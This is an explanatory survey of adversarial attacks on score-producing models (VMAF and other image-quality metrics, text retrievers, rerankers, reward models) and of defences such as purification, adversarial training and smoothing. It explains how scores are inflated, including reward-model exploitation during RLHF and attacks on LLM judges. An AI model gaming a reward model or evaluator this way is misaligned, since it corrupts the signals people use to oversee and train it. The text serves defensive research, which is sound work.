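# Purification, adversarial training and certified defences for models that output scores

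## What is a learned evaluator, and what does it mean to attack its score?

A learned evaluator is a model that takes an input, such as an image, a text or a response to a prompt, and returns a number for how good, relevant or similar it is. Engineers fit it to human judgements, usually ratings or choices between pairs, and then use it where asking people would take too long or cost too much. Because the fit is never perfect, some inputs score higher than others that people like just as much, and anyone who gains from a high score has a reason to look for such inputs.

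An image-quality metric predicts how good people would find an image. Full-reference metrics compare the image with an original, while no-reference metrics use only the image itself. No-reference metrics can therefore be used in more places, but *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2024) points out that they are also easier to attack. The best-known evaluator for video is VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), a full-reference metric from Netflix that *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li et al., 2026) calls a de facto industry standard. VMAF combines a handful of hand-designed measures into a score from 0 to 100 using a support-vector regressor, a fairly old kind of statistical model, rather than a neural network. Its weaknesses, discussed below, are therefore not specific to deep learning.

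Perceptual similarity metrics score how alike two images look to people. A common test checks whether a metric, given a reference image and two candidates, picks the candidate that people find closer to the reference. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) studies attacks that alter the reference, which someone might use to defeat a content filter or a tool that traces where an image came from.

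*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats the adversarial robustness of three kinds of model as one problem. A dense retriever turns a search query and a passage into vectors and scores the passage by the cosine of the angle between them. A reranker processes the query and passage together and predicts the passage's relevance, so that a search system can sort the retriever's results. A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt.

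People put these scores to four main uses:

- **Thresholding.** Anything above a pass mark goes through. Janowski reports from meetings of video-quality specialists that companies often treat mean opinion scores (the average rating from a panel of viewers) as absolute and rely on fixed thresholds. An evaluator that predicts such ratings can take over the threshold along with them.
- **Ranking.** Microsoft orders image results in its Bing search engine partly by a learned aesthetic score. It trained the 2021 version as a regression, so that the gap between two scores would grow with how clearly the judges preferred one image.
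- **Best of several.** A language model writes n responses, a reward model scores them all, and the user gets the winner.
- **Training objective.** Engineers adjust another system until its outputs score higher, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes from a reward model. Here an attack needs no attacker, since the training process itself can find the evaluator's mistakes.

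### Who wants a higher score

The best-documented case is in video compression. Public comparisons rank codecs (programs that compress and decompress video) by quality metrics, and a good rank is worth money. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) showed that adjusting colour and contrast could raise VMAF while an older metric, SSIM, stayed level or improved, and warned that competitors could use this to cheat in codec comparisons. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tuned such preprocessing and raised VMAF by up to 218.8%. For most of their methods, viewers rated the processed video's quality as unchanged or worse.

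The open-source encoder libaom has a mode called "tune=vmaf". In the source code that AOMedia publishes, one routine sharpens a frame slightly, computes VMAF, and repeats while the score keeps rising, up to a fixed number of rounds. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) cites a result from the mode's developers in which preprocessing cut the bitrate by 37.91% at equal VMAF, compared with 4.69% from optimising the compression itself.

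In the Netflix memo *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, Li (2020) explains where the extra points come from. One component of VMAF estimates how much of the original's detail survives in the copy, using a gain term g for local contrast. Compression blurs the image, so g is normally below 1. Multiplying the contrast of the whole image by 1.5 makes g equal 1.5, and the estimate of surviving detail then exceeds the detail in the original. When Li switched off the usual cap of 100, a histogram-equalised frame scored 144 against its original, while the original scored 97.4 against itself.

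Li's remedy was a variant, VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), that caps g at 1 and leaves lower values unchanged. On one test frame, libaom scored 104.8 with the tuning mode and 95.1 without it. Under VMAF NEG, the same two encodes scored 87.7 and 93.4, which reversed their ranking. This is only one frame of one clip, but such a reversal would decide a codec comparison. VMAF NEG is also vulnerable to attack, since Siniukov and colleagues raised its scores by up to 23.6%.

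Attackers have a similar motive in search. Tamber and colleagues describe corpus poisoning, in which someone plants passages in a searchable collection so that advertising or misinformation ranks highly for chosen queries.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write f for the evaluator and x for an honest input. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ that solves

$$\max_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x', x) \le r,$$

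where ρ measures the distance between the two inputs and r, the perturbation radius, is the largest change the attacker may make. The limit stands in for something harder to write down. *SEGA* (2025), which presents an attack on no-reference metrics, states the real condition outright: human observers should give both images the same score. Without some such condition the problem is trivial, because the attacker could replace a bad photograph with a good one.

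Papers on images mostly use two distances. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every value at once, each by a small amount. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an L2 limit restricts the total change, which the attacker may spread across the image or concentrate in one place. Radii quoted in the two norms are easy to confuse, but the same change can have a very different size in each. For example, a colour image of 512 × 384 pixels has 589,824 values. If each value is on a scale from 0 to 1 and moves by 4/255, which is four of the 256 brightness levels, the change has an L∞ norm of about 0.016 and an L2 norm of about 12. An L2 radius of 1 on the same image would allow a change of only a third of one brightness level at every value, or a change in a single value from fully dark to fully bright.

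Many real manipulations exceed both limits. Sharpening and recolouring can change pixel values a lot while the image still looks natural. Text has no obvious norm, because a word can't be changed by 0.01. Tamber and colleagues therefore let their attacks swap characters, words or tokens for up to 512 steps and count the edits. They also insert whole sentences.

The changes an attacker can find depend on their access to the evaluator. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient of the score, which shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each value in the image would move the score. A black-box attacker cannot compute this gradient and must either query the evaluator repeatedly or build the change on another model and hope it transfers. *SEGA* builds the change on source models whose parameters the attacker has, then uses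 it against a target model whose parameters are hidden. Some attacks do not need a new computation for each image. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes a universal noise pattern that raises the score of almost any image it is added to.

Video codecs have versions of both black-box routes. The libaom loop queries VMAF at every step. In 2026, *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode* introduced a newer encoder mode that applies a fixed sharpening recipe to raise VMAF without running it.

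Whether an attacker knows about the defence is separate from whether they have access to the model. Suppose the defender mirrors every image left to right before scoring it. Noise computed for the original orientation lands in the wrong places and loses most of its effect. An attacker who knows about the mirroring can compute noise for the mirrored image and flip it back. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence, like this one, is called adaptive. Gushchin and colleagues simulated adaptive attacks by joining each differentiable defence to the evaluator and taking gradients through both. For mirroring, agreement with human rankings under attack fell from 0.71 with unaware attackers to 0.36 with adaptive ones, so testing a defence only against unaware attackers is not enough.

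### Why a score is harder to defend than a label

Most work on adversarial inputs concerns classifiers, which return a label such as "cat". If "cat" leads "dog" by a wide margin internally, an attacker can shift the internal numbers a good deal without changing the label, and the attack fails unless the label changes. A model that outputs a score has no such margin, so even a small shift changes its output.

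A little calculus makes this concrete. For a small change, the largest gain available under an L2 limit is roughly r times the length of the gradient. Under an L∞ limit it is r times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Either quantity is positive unless the gradient is exactly zero. With 589,824 entries the L∞ sum adds up quickly: at r = 4/255, an average slope of about 0.0003 points per value is enough to raise the score by three points. (The estimate treats the evaluator as linear near x, which is crude but gives the right idea of scale.)

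Whether a three-point change in a score matters depends on how the score is used, even when the evaluator and the attack stay the same. If three images score 62, 60 and 58 and the pass mark is 50, all three pass, and all would still pass if each lost three points. Their ranking is more fragile. If only the last image gains three points, it reaches 61 and moves into second place. If only the middle one does, it reaches 63 and takes first place, which is all that matters when the user keeps only the best image. The tolerated shift, τ, is the largest change in the score that the user accepts. The pass mark allows τ up to 8, the distance from 58 down to 50. The ranking is safe only for τ below 2 if one image at a time can move, and below 1 if all of them can move in either direction, because neighbours can then close the gap from both sides. A threshold turns the score back into a label with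 a margin, at least for inputs that do not score close to the threshold.

The attacker's aim is also easier to meet than in classification, where an attack often has to produce a particular wrong label. Someone inflating a score usually wants any increase, so even a small one is a partial success. Some researchers set the goal more broadly. *SEGA*, for example, pushes scores above 50 down and the others up. In the commercial cases, though, attackers only want higher scores.

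The most awkward difference from classification is that changing the image may also change the right answer. A noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but the noise may make it a slightly worse photograph, and its true score should then fall. Gushchin and colleagues face this problem when they train evaluators on attacked images, because the old human ratings no longer fit and collecting new ones for every altered image is impractical. The true score can also rise. Li grants that sharpening can please viewers if applied properly, but objects that VMAF still rises when it is overdone. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, raised VMAF by about 60% by changing brightness by around ten levels in a limited region, with almost no change in how the image looked. That entire gain is false, but when sharpening raises the score, part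 of the gain may be real, and a defence that restores the old score exactly would then be wrong too.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers who test image metrics mostly report two numbers, one of which is rank correlation. This is Spearman's coefficient between the evaluator's scores and human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On unattacked inputs it measures clean accuracy, and its drop on attacked inputs shows how much of the ordering an attack destroys. Across the seven undefended metrics that Gushchin and colleagues tested, the average correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.45 under attack.

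Score error is the average size of the shift in the score, as a share of the evaluator's range:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f(x_i') - f(x_i)|}{\text{range of } f} \times 100\%.$$

Dividing by the range makes D comparable between an evaluator that scores from 0 to 1 and one that scores from 0 to 100. Gushchin and colleagues report an average D of 110% for one defence under adaptive attack. D could not exceed 100% if the range were the largest difference between any two possible scores, as it is defined, so the ranges they used must have been narrower. The percentages are therefore better read as a relative scale.

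Score error and rank correlation can differ on which change to the scores is worse. Suppose people would rank the three images above in the same order as their scores of 62, 60 and 58. Adding three points to each score gives an error of 3% but leaves the rank correlation at 1. Adding three points to only the last score gives an error of 1% but lowers the correlation to 0.5, so it does more harm if the scores are used for ranking. If they are used with a pass mark of 61, the uniform shift does more harm because it passes two images that should fail, while the single shift passes one.

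Tamber and colleagues measure attacks on text scorers by their success rate. An attack on a reward model succeeds when a response that human judges rejected outscores the one they chose. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds when an irrelevant passage ranks first. Their test for inserted sentences is far stricter on the model. They add an unrelated sentence to a good text and count any increase in score as a success, which amounts to setting τ to zero. They also found that models look more robust than they are when the attacker gets too few steps, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the attacker was allowed.

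### Three families of defence

Purification compresses, denoises or otherwise transforms the input to remove the attack before an unchanged evaluator scores it. Adversarial training fits the evaluator on inputs altered to make it err, in the hope that it will learn to score them correctly. Certified defences build a scorer with a proof, called a certificate, that the score stays within given bounds for every change to the input up to radius r. The usual method, randomised smoothing, scores many noisy copies of the input and reports the mean or median score. Purification and adversarial training are empirical defences, and *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2025) notes that the empirical defences so far proposed for image-quality metrics offer no theoretical guarantee.

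## How does purifying the input protect a score, and why can it change the right answer?

A purifier is a transformation P that runs before the evaluator, so the system reports f(P(x)) instead of f(x). Purification is easy to add because the evaluator doesn't need retraining, and one purifier can serve several evaluators that take the same kind of input. The purifier normally runs on every input because attacked inputs aren't labelled as such.

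Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, describe the aim as finding a P that minimises

$$|f(P(x')) - f(x)| + \lambda\,\rho(P(x'), x),$$

where x′ is the attacked version of x, ρ is a distance between images and λ sets how much that distance counts. The purifier should bring back the old score and also the old image. For a classifier the image matters much less. Both targets refer to x, which the defender doesn't have when the attacked image arrives, so the formula can grade a purifier in an experiment but can't steer it in use.

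### From mirroring to diffusion

**Geometric transforms**, such as rotating, cropping, resizing and the mirroring described above, shift the attacker's perturbation out of position and take almost no compute. Rotation and cropping are often random, so even an attacker who knows about them can't predict where each pixel will land.

**Compression** discards detail that people barely notice. JPEG splits an image into small blocks, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding often removes a faint perturbation. Reducing the number of colours works in much the same way.

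**Blurring** averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels rapid changes between them. A Gaussian filter does this across the whole image. A bilateral filter gives more weight to neighbours of similar brightness, which keeps edges sharper. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values around it.

**Learned restoration** uses a neural network to repair the image. MPRNet removes blur, rain streaks and noise in three stages. Real-ESRGAN is designed to enlarge poor images, but it can also clean them at their original size. Neither network was trained on attacked images. Gushchin and colleagues also built a small three-layer network, the FCN filter, and trained it to undo one particular recolouring attack.

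**Diffusion purification** uses an image generator. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually drowns an image in noise, and running that reversal from pure noise produces a new image. The best-known purifier of this kind, DiffPure, starts from the attacked image instead:

1. Add noise up to a chosen time t. In the usual notation this gives $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from 1 at the start of the process towards 0 at the end.
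2. Run the learned reverse process from time t back to 0. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current image and removes a little of it. The final image is P(x′).

The choice of t matters a great deal. Dividing the formula by √ᾱ shows that the noisy image is the original, plus the attack, plus noise with standard deviation s = √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ). Suppose s is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attack from the previous section moved each value by 4/255, or about 0.016, so the noise at any single pixel is about six times larger. Much of the attack is still present in the noisy image, however, because the attack has an L2 norm of about 12 across the whole image, while the noise along the attack's direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises DiffPure's design on these grounds, arguing that perturbations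 persist through the noising step and can end up in the purified image. The reverse process must therefore do much of the cleaning, as it moves the image towards the kind of picture the model was built to generate.

A larger t hides more of the attack with noise, but also more of the photograph. Fine texture is lost first, because it is faint in most photographs, followed by edges, small objects and faces. The reverse process replaces what was lost with detail that would be plausible in that sort of picture. It removes grain when t is small, but when t is large it may return a convincing photograph of a different person. At the largest values of t, the output is almost unrelated to the input.

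One alternative is to start the reverse process from random noise and use the attacked image only as a guide. This keeps the perturbation out of the starting point, but *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* notes that it requires a gradient calculation at every reverse step, which further slows an already slow method.

### When the cleaned image deserves a different score

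An image-quality metric has to measure noise, blur and compression artefacts, and most purifiers remove or add them. *FS-IQA* (2025) warns that if a noise-adding defence smooths out or masks subtle compression artefacts, the metric may miss them and will agree less well with people's judgements.

Diffusion purification can change the right score even for images that nobody has attacked. For example, a grainy photograph might deserve a score of 45 and get 45 from an evaluator. Purification removes the grain, and the evaluator then returns 60. The evaluator has scored the cleaned copy correctly, since a person might also give it 60, but the website will display the grainy original. Purification also removes some of the grass texture from a fine photograph of a meadow, whose score drops from 80 to 72. The gap between the two photographs shrinks from 35 points to 12.

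Purifying an image x leaves its correct score unchanged only if the purified image P(x) has the same true quality as x. Mirroring nearly meets this condition, unless the image contains writing. Cropping fails it if the crop removes the defect. Blurring and diffusion routinely fail it. In the larger benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, Gaussian blur and DiffPure each lowered rank correlation on unattacked images from 0.75 to about 0.57.

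Purification can also give an attacked image the wrong score. A visible perturbation lowers the image's true score, but a perfect purifier would still restore the score of the original image x. The attacker then gains nothing, but the score does not reflect the damage.

It helps to split the error that remains after purification into two parts:

$$f(P(x')) - f(x) = \big[f(P(x')) - f(P(x))\big] + \big[f(P(x)) - f(x)\big].$$

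The left bracket is the attacker's remaining advantage once every image goes through the purifier. The right bracket is the purifier's effect on an unattacked image. If an attack raises scores and the purifier lowers them, the two parts partly cancel, and the total can be small even though the attacker still has a substantial advantage. Gushchin and colleagues therefore report the error in their benchmark against both the score of the original and the score of the purified original.

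### Sixteen purifiers against ten attacks

The 2024 purifier study by Gushchin and colleagues is early work, but it shows this cancellation fairly clearly. They took images from a public collection made for a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks, applied ten attacks to each, and ran the results through 16 purifiers. All the attacks aimed to raise the score, and they were computed against the undefended metric. Most adjusted pixels along the metric's gradient, under some limit on visible change, and one, AdvCF, altered the colours with a filter like those in photo editors. The study covered three no-reference metrics, but its main results are for Linearity, which the researchers chose partly because it was moderately hard to attack.

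Their "gain score" is the absolute difference between the purified image's score and the untouched original's score, divided by the original's score. The table lists it for clean images and for a group of standard gradient attacks. The correlation column compares the metric's scores on purified images with its own scores on the clean ones, so it measures consistency rather than agreement with people.

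| Purifier | Score shift, clean images | Score shift, gradient attacks | Correlation with the metric's own clean scores | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 4% | 9% | 0.73 | 36.7 |
| Random crop | 2% | 32% | 0.63 | 29.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 24% | 11% | 0.47 | 16.7 |
| MPRNet | 7% | 20% | 0.61 | 6.3 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 7% | 50% | 0.56 | 10.2 |
| FCN filter | 4% | 57% | 0.62 | 35.6 |
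| DiffPure | 15% | 8% | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| DiffPure, then sharpening | 11% | 8% | 0.75 | 2.9 |

After Gaussian blur or DiffPure, clean images end up further from their original scores than attacked images do from their pre-attack scores. This makes sense if both methods lower every score and only partly remove the attack, so that its remaining gain offsets some of the loss. Gushchin and colleagues suggest that blur damages quality enough to push the score below its original value. Suppose DiffPure's average shifts are both downwards and apply to a single image with a score of 60. After purification, the clean version scores 51 and the attacked version 55, so the attack still gains four points.

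Purifiers that hardly change clean scores, such as cropping, the FCN filter and Real-ESRGAN, tend to leave large score shifts under attack. Mirroring is the exception, but only against attackers who don't know about it.

DiffPure's output was somewhat blurred, and the researchers tried two repairs. Sharpening the output helped a little. Copying edge pixels from the attacked image back into the purified one raised the shift under gradient attacks to 25%, although the shift on clean images was only 7%. The researchers suggest that Linearity depends heavily on edges, but it seems at least as likely that the copied pixels restored part of the attack.

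The FCN filter's results reflect what it was trained for. It left a shift of 4% against the recolouring attack, the lowest of any purifier, but was the worst of the sixteen against gradient attacks. Its training images also came from the same collection as the test images, which may have inflated its results. The results for JPEG match those for resizing to the last digit in everything but speed, which looks like a copying error, so we can conclude little about either method from this study.

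For a later version of the 2024 paper, Gushchin, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2025), in *Adversarial Purification for No-Reference Image-Quality Metrics*, collected 72,425 judgements from 2,897 people, who chose the better-looking of two purified images. The 2024 paper had reported that people liked the output of Real-ESRGAN, MPRNet and the DiffPure variants best. But under gradient attacks, the scores of Real-ESRGAN's output differed from those of the clean originals by an average of 50% of the original score, so an attack can still affect the score of an image that looks well restored. Each pair in the survey came from the same attacked image and differed only in the purifier, so the results can rank purifiers by appearance but can't show how much any of them changed an image's quality from that of the input. Human ratings of images before and after purification would be needed to measure that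 change, and so to tell how much cleaning an image conflicts with measuring its quality.

### Purifying text

For text, the obvious way to purify the input is to have a language model paraphrase the response and then score the paraphrase with the reward model. Odd strings of characters and phrases that happen to inflate the score are unlikely to survive, but so are many real faults. A correct answer in clumsy, disorganised English becomes clear and tidy, so if the score is supposed to cover clarity, the right score for the paraphrase is higher than for the original. If the score covers only whether the arithmetic is right, a faithful paraphrase does no harm, but one that corrects an arithmetic slip also changes the right score.

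Few people seem to have tested paraphrasing inputs before a reward model scores them, so the evidence comes from related problems. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) considers paraphrasing as a defence against instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. On harmless prompts, the average text-quality score rose from 0.287 to 0.305 with paraphrasing. The difference is small, and the paraphraser rewrote prompts rather than the responses to be scored, so this is at most a hint that rewriting can improve what a judge later measures. According to the paper, complicated prompts would probably lose detail, paraphrasing requires an extra model call, and a cheaper paraphraser may lose more detail.

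A paraphraser can also return something that isn't a paraphrase. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used GPT-4o to paraphrase the inputs to a language-model classifier. With a prompt that earlier work recommended, GPT-4o kept returning the same sentence about its training cut-off date. A different prompt fixed this. If a reward model had been scoring the output, it would have given every response the score of that irrelevant sentence. A paraphraser may also refuse to rewrite text that it classifies as harmful, in which case the evaluator receives the refusal instead.

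A search system can avoid this conflict by paraphrasing the query and leaving the passage unchanged. The passage keeps its faults, but a text tuned to one wording of a question may match another wording less well. The purifier still has to cover every part of the input that can affect the score. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested paraphrasing on a system that retrieves pairs of images and texts, using five GPT-4 paraphrases of each query. Paraphrasing had a moderate effect on one version of the attack and very little on a stronger version. The paper attributes this to the stronger version working through the query's image, which the defence had left unchanged.

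Retokenisation is perhaps the closest text equivalent to mirroring. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and retokenising splits the same words into different tokens. A person would see no change, so the right score stays the same, but an attack that depends on particular tokens may stop working. An attacker who knows about the defence can presumably search for text that works with the new tokens. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) includes retokenisation in a framework for testing language models that grade other models' answers, alongside several ways of marking off or reinforcing the grading instructions.

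The same framework includes filters, which block suspicious inputs before they reach the judge. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is under a language model and rejects it if it is too improbable. This should catch gibberish from an automated search, but it is much less likely to catch fluent sentences, such as those Tamber and colleagues inserted into good texts. It may also block a garbled but honest response, which ought to receive a low score rather than none. Gushchin, Antsiferova and Vatolin left detection out of their study of images because it may miss new or subtle attacks and offers no way to handle the inputs it catches.

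### Why a purifier guarantees nothing

Placing P in front of f creates a new function, h(x) = f(P(x)), and the attacker can attack h. If both parts are differentiable, the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla h(x) = J_P(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f(P(x)),$$

where J_P describes how each value in the purified image responds to each value in the input. The purifier reshapes the evaluator's gradient but has no reason to make it zero. It may remove the directions that the attacker was using before and leave others.

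No purifier can remove every small perturbation without also removing the differences between images. Suppose P returned exactly the same output for any two images within distance r of each other. Any photograph can be turned into any other through a series of changes no larger than r, and P's output would stay the same at every step. P would therefore return one image for all inputs, and every score would be the same. Purification can therefore only work around some images, with gaps between them where P's output can change.

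Classification offers some hope of such gaps, because few natural images lie halfway between a cat and a lorry. Quality scoring doesn't, because there is a continuous range of lightly compressed images between a clean photograph and a heavily compressed copy, all natural and all deserving slightly different scores. Allowing a tolerated shift τ weakens the argument but doesn't remove it. If h can move by at most τ for each change of size r, the scores of two images k such steps apart can differ by at most kτ. A purifier that makes scores very steady therefore also limits how well they can separate good images from slightly worse ones.

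Rounding makes the problem harder to see. JPEG's output stays constant under tiny changes to the input, then jumps when a value crosses a rounding boundary. The computed gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack makes no progress and the defence appears to work. But an attacker can still exploit the jumps by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation, computing a useful gradient from it and testing the result on the real JPEG step. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Keep It Real* that one early paper presented JPEG as a very effective defence for classifiers, and another bypassed it entirely by making it differentiable.

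### How diffusion purifiers came to look safer than they were

Diffusion purifiers have also looked stronger than they were, and this took longer to discover because attacking one properly takes a lot of computation. *NADD* (2026) notes that the reverse process can run to several hundred steps, and an exact gradient has to pass back through all of them. With 200 steps, 20 random draws per gradient and 100 rounds of attack, a single image needs 400,000 forward passes through the network, plus the backward passes. Researchers took shortcuts, and when a shortcut gives a poor gradient, the attack is weak and the test overstates the defence's strength.

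One common shortcut, the adjoint method, gives an exact gradient in theory but depends on a numerical solver that can be unreliable. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites experiments in which this method overstated the robustness of purifiers. Another approach runs the real purifier forwards but computes the gradient as if the purifier had changed nothing, which is reasonable only if its output is close to its input. A third uses a surrogate for the reverse process with fewer and longer steps, and *NADD* describes this as the most precise of the approximations. *NADD* also rejects tests that hide the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker, because a white-box attacker would have them.

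Randomness adds to the confusion. A diffusion purifier draws new noise each time, so a gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. As *VideoPure* (2025) explains, the attacker can average over many runs. For a score the relevant identity is

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}[f(P(x'))] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_{x'} f(P(x'))],$$

so the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score. Twenty independent draws reduce the typical random error by a factor of about 4.5. Testing against a single draw can therefore make a purifier look much stronger than it is.

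Later evaluations with more accurate gradients lowered the earlier estimates of how much purification helps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one extensive re-test found the gains from diffusion purification had been overestimated, and that another measured 45.83% accuracy under attack. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients with less memory, and describes purifiers as particularly susceptible when attacks use accurate gradients.

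Even a careful attack may stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents have to act on, using an attack that is designed with knowledge of the defence and averages over its noise. When the researchers continued the attack to 180 rounds on 20 web-shop pages, accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another. The 15-point figure is very uncertain because there were so few pages (the interval runs from 2.5 to 30), but a drop that large is enough to change a ranking of defences. The researchers also allowed larger changes to check that accuracy kept falling, because a failure to fall would suggest a broken gradient. At 128/255, half the brightness range, accuracy was down to 30% and 35%.

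Some purifiers do withstand attack. Räber and colleagues built strong adaptive attacks against learned compression models and found that the models with highly realistic reconstructions were much harder to attack. *Keep It Real* suggests that masked gradients don't fully explain this, because the realistic models lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attack, while a less realistic one that had relied on masked gradients proved vulnerable. This is the best evidence here for purification, at least for classifiers. But the realism that seems to protect a classifier may be a problem for an image-quality metric. A realistic reconstruction of a badly compressed photograph looks like a good photograph, so it would remove the defects the metric should measure.

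A purifier that keeps a classifier's label right may still leave enough of an attack to change a ranking, so the percentages from classifiers don't apply to scores. The lessons about testing still hold, because the attacker's problem has the same form when the score replaces the classifier's loss.

If the purifier draws new noise on every submission, the same image gets a slightly different score each time, and anyone who can resubmit it can keep the best result. If the scores vary roughly normally with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 20 tries is on average about 3.7 points above the mean. Averaging over several runs reduces this advantage but multiplies the purification time, which Gushchin and colleagues already report as 2.6 seconds per image.

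## How does adversarial training work when the label is a number?

Adversarial training changes the evaluator and leaves its input alone. Engineers attack the evaluator while they train it, and adjust its parameters so that it scores the attacked images correctly. Gushchin and colleagues write the objective for image-quality metrics as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

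where θ stands for the evaluator's parameters, y is the human score for image x, δ is the change an attack makes, and L is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The inner maximum finds the worst change to each image within the perturbation radius r. The outer minimum looks for parameters that keep the average worst-case error small.

The attack in this formula maximises the error, which is slightly different from maximising the score. The worst change pushes the score further up if the evaluator overrates an image, and further down if it underrates the image. Some of the training therefore goes into resisting downward attacks, which matter less to a defender who only fears inflated scores.

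### The training loop and what it costs

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so an attack stands in for it:

1. Take a batch of images with their human scores.
2. Give each image a random perturbation δ in which no value exceeds r.
3. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the image. Move every value of δ a small step in the direction that increases the error, and trim anything outside ±r.
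4. Repeat step 3 until it has run k times.
5. Update θ to reduce the error on the attacked images.
6. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the evaluator has changed.

This attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), has no random start and moves every value by the full r in one step.

An ordinary training update needs one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each attack step needs the same pair of passes, so adversarial training with k attack steps needs k + 1 pairs per update. A ten-step attack therefore makes training take about eleven times as much compute. This figure is approximate because attack steps can skip the gradients for the parameters, and many recipes add clean images to the final update.

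Adversarial training does not slow down scoring, because it changes the evaluator's weights but not its layers, and each image still needs one forward pass. A diffusion purifier, by contrast, adds seconds per image.

### The linear case

The effect of adversarial training is easy to see in a linear evaluator, because the worst attack has an exact formula. Let the score be f(x) = w·x, and let the attacker add a perturbation δ that changes each input value by at most r. The score then changes by w·δ. The attacker raises it most by adding r wherever the weight is positive and subtracting r wherever it is negative, which increases the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, written r‖w‖₁. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

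With w = (3, −1, 0.5) and r = 0.1, the absolute weights add up to 4.5, so the score can move by 0.45 either way. Suppose the input is (1, 2, 2), which scores 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and the human score is 2.2. The error is 0.2. The worst attack changes the input to (0.9, 2.1, 1.9), which scores 1.55, and the error grows to 0.65. In general the attacker adds r‖w‖₁ to whatever error is already there, so the worst squared error is

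$$\big(|y-w\cdot x| + r\|w\|_1\big)^2 = (y-w\cdot x)^2 + 2r\,|y-w\cdot x|\,\|w\|_1 + r^2\|w\|_1^2.$$

In the example it rises from 0.04 to about 0.42.

The first term on the right is the ordinary squared error. The other two grow with the weights, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula for other norms, with a different measure of the size of the weights for each. It also compares adversarial training with Lasso, a standard method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the squared error. On records of 442 diabetes patients, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of the penalty varied. One difference is that the middle term multiplies the penalty by the error, so the penalty is heavier on examples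 that the model fits badly.

### What small weights cost

Suppose a single feature x predicts the human score. It is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the human score is x plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. For a positive weight w, the clean mean squared error is s² = 0.25 + (1 − w)², and the worst-case error averages

$$s^2 + 2rws\sqrt{2/\pi} + r^2w^2.$$

A weight of 1 gives the lowest error on clean inputs, 0.25, but its worst-case error at r = 0.5 is 0.90. A weight of about 0.73 minimises the worst-case error, lowering it to 0.79 but raising the clean error to 0.32.

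This exchange does not make a ranking harder to attack when the model has only one feature, because the training just compresses the scores. Two inputs that used to score one point apart now score 0.73 apart, and the most an attacker can add to a score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.365. Both have shrunk by 27%, so an attacker still needs the same change to the input to overtake a rival.

A real gain in robustness requires the evaluator to rely more on some features than others. Suppose two features predict quality equally well, but ordinary images typically differ by 10 in the first and by 0.1 in the second. To make a typical difference worth one point, the evaluator needs a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and 10 on the second. An attacker who can move either feature by 0.1 can then change the score by 0.01 points through the first and by one point through the second. The penalty on weights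 moves the evaluator towards the first feature, which makes rankings harder to disturb. Accuracy falls to the extent that the second feature held information the first one lacks. In photographs, that information may well include faint noise and compression artefacts.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) studies the clean error and the error under attack from this example, which it calls the standard risk and the adversarial risk, in models with many Gaussian features. According to *Robust Linear Regression* (2023), the exact curves of the best attainable pairs of these errors, worked out in 2020, show a trade-off. But it also finds that, for any attack strength, there is a threshold of clean error above which no trade-off is needed. A rather inaccurate model may therefore be able to become more robust without losing clean accuracy, while a very accurate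 one may have to lose some.

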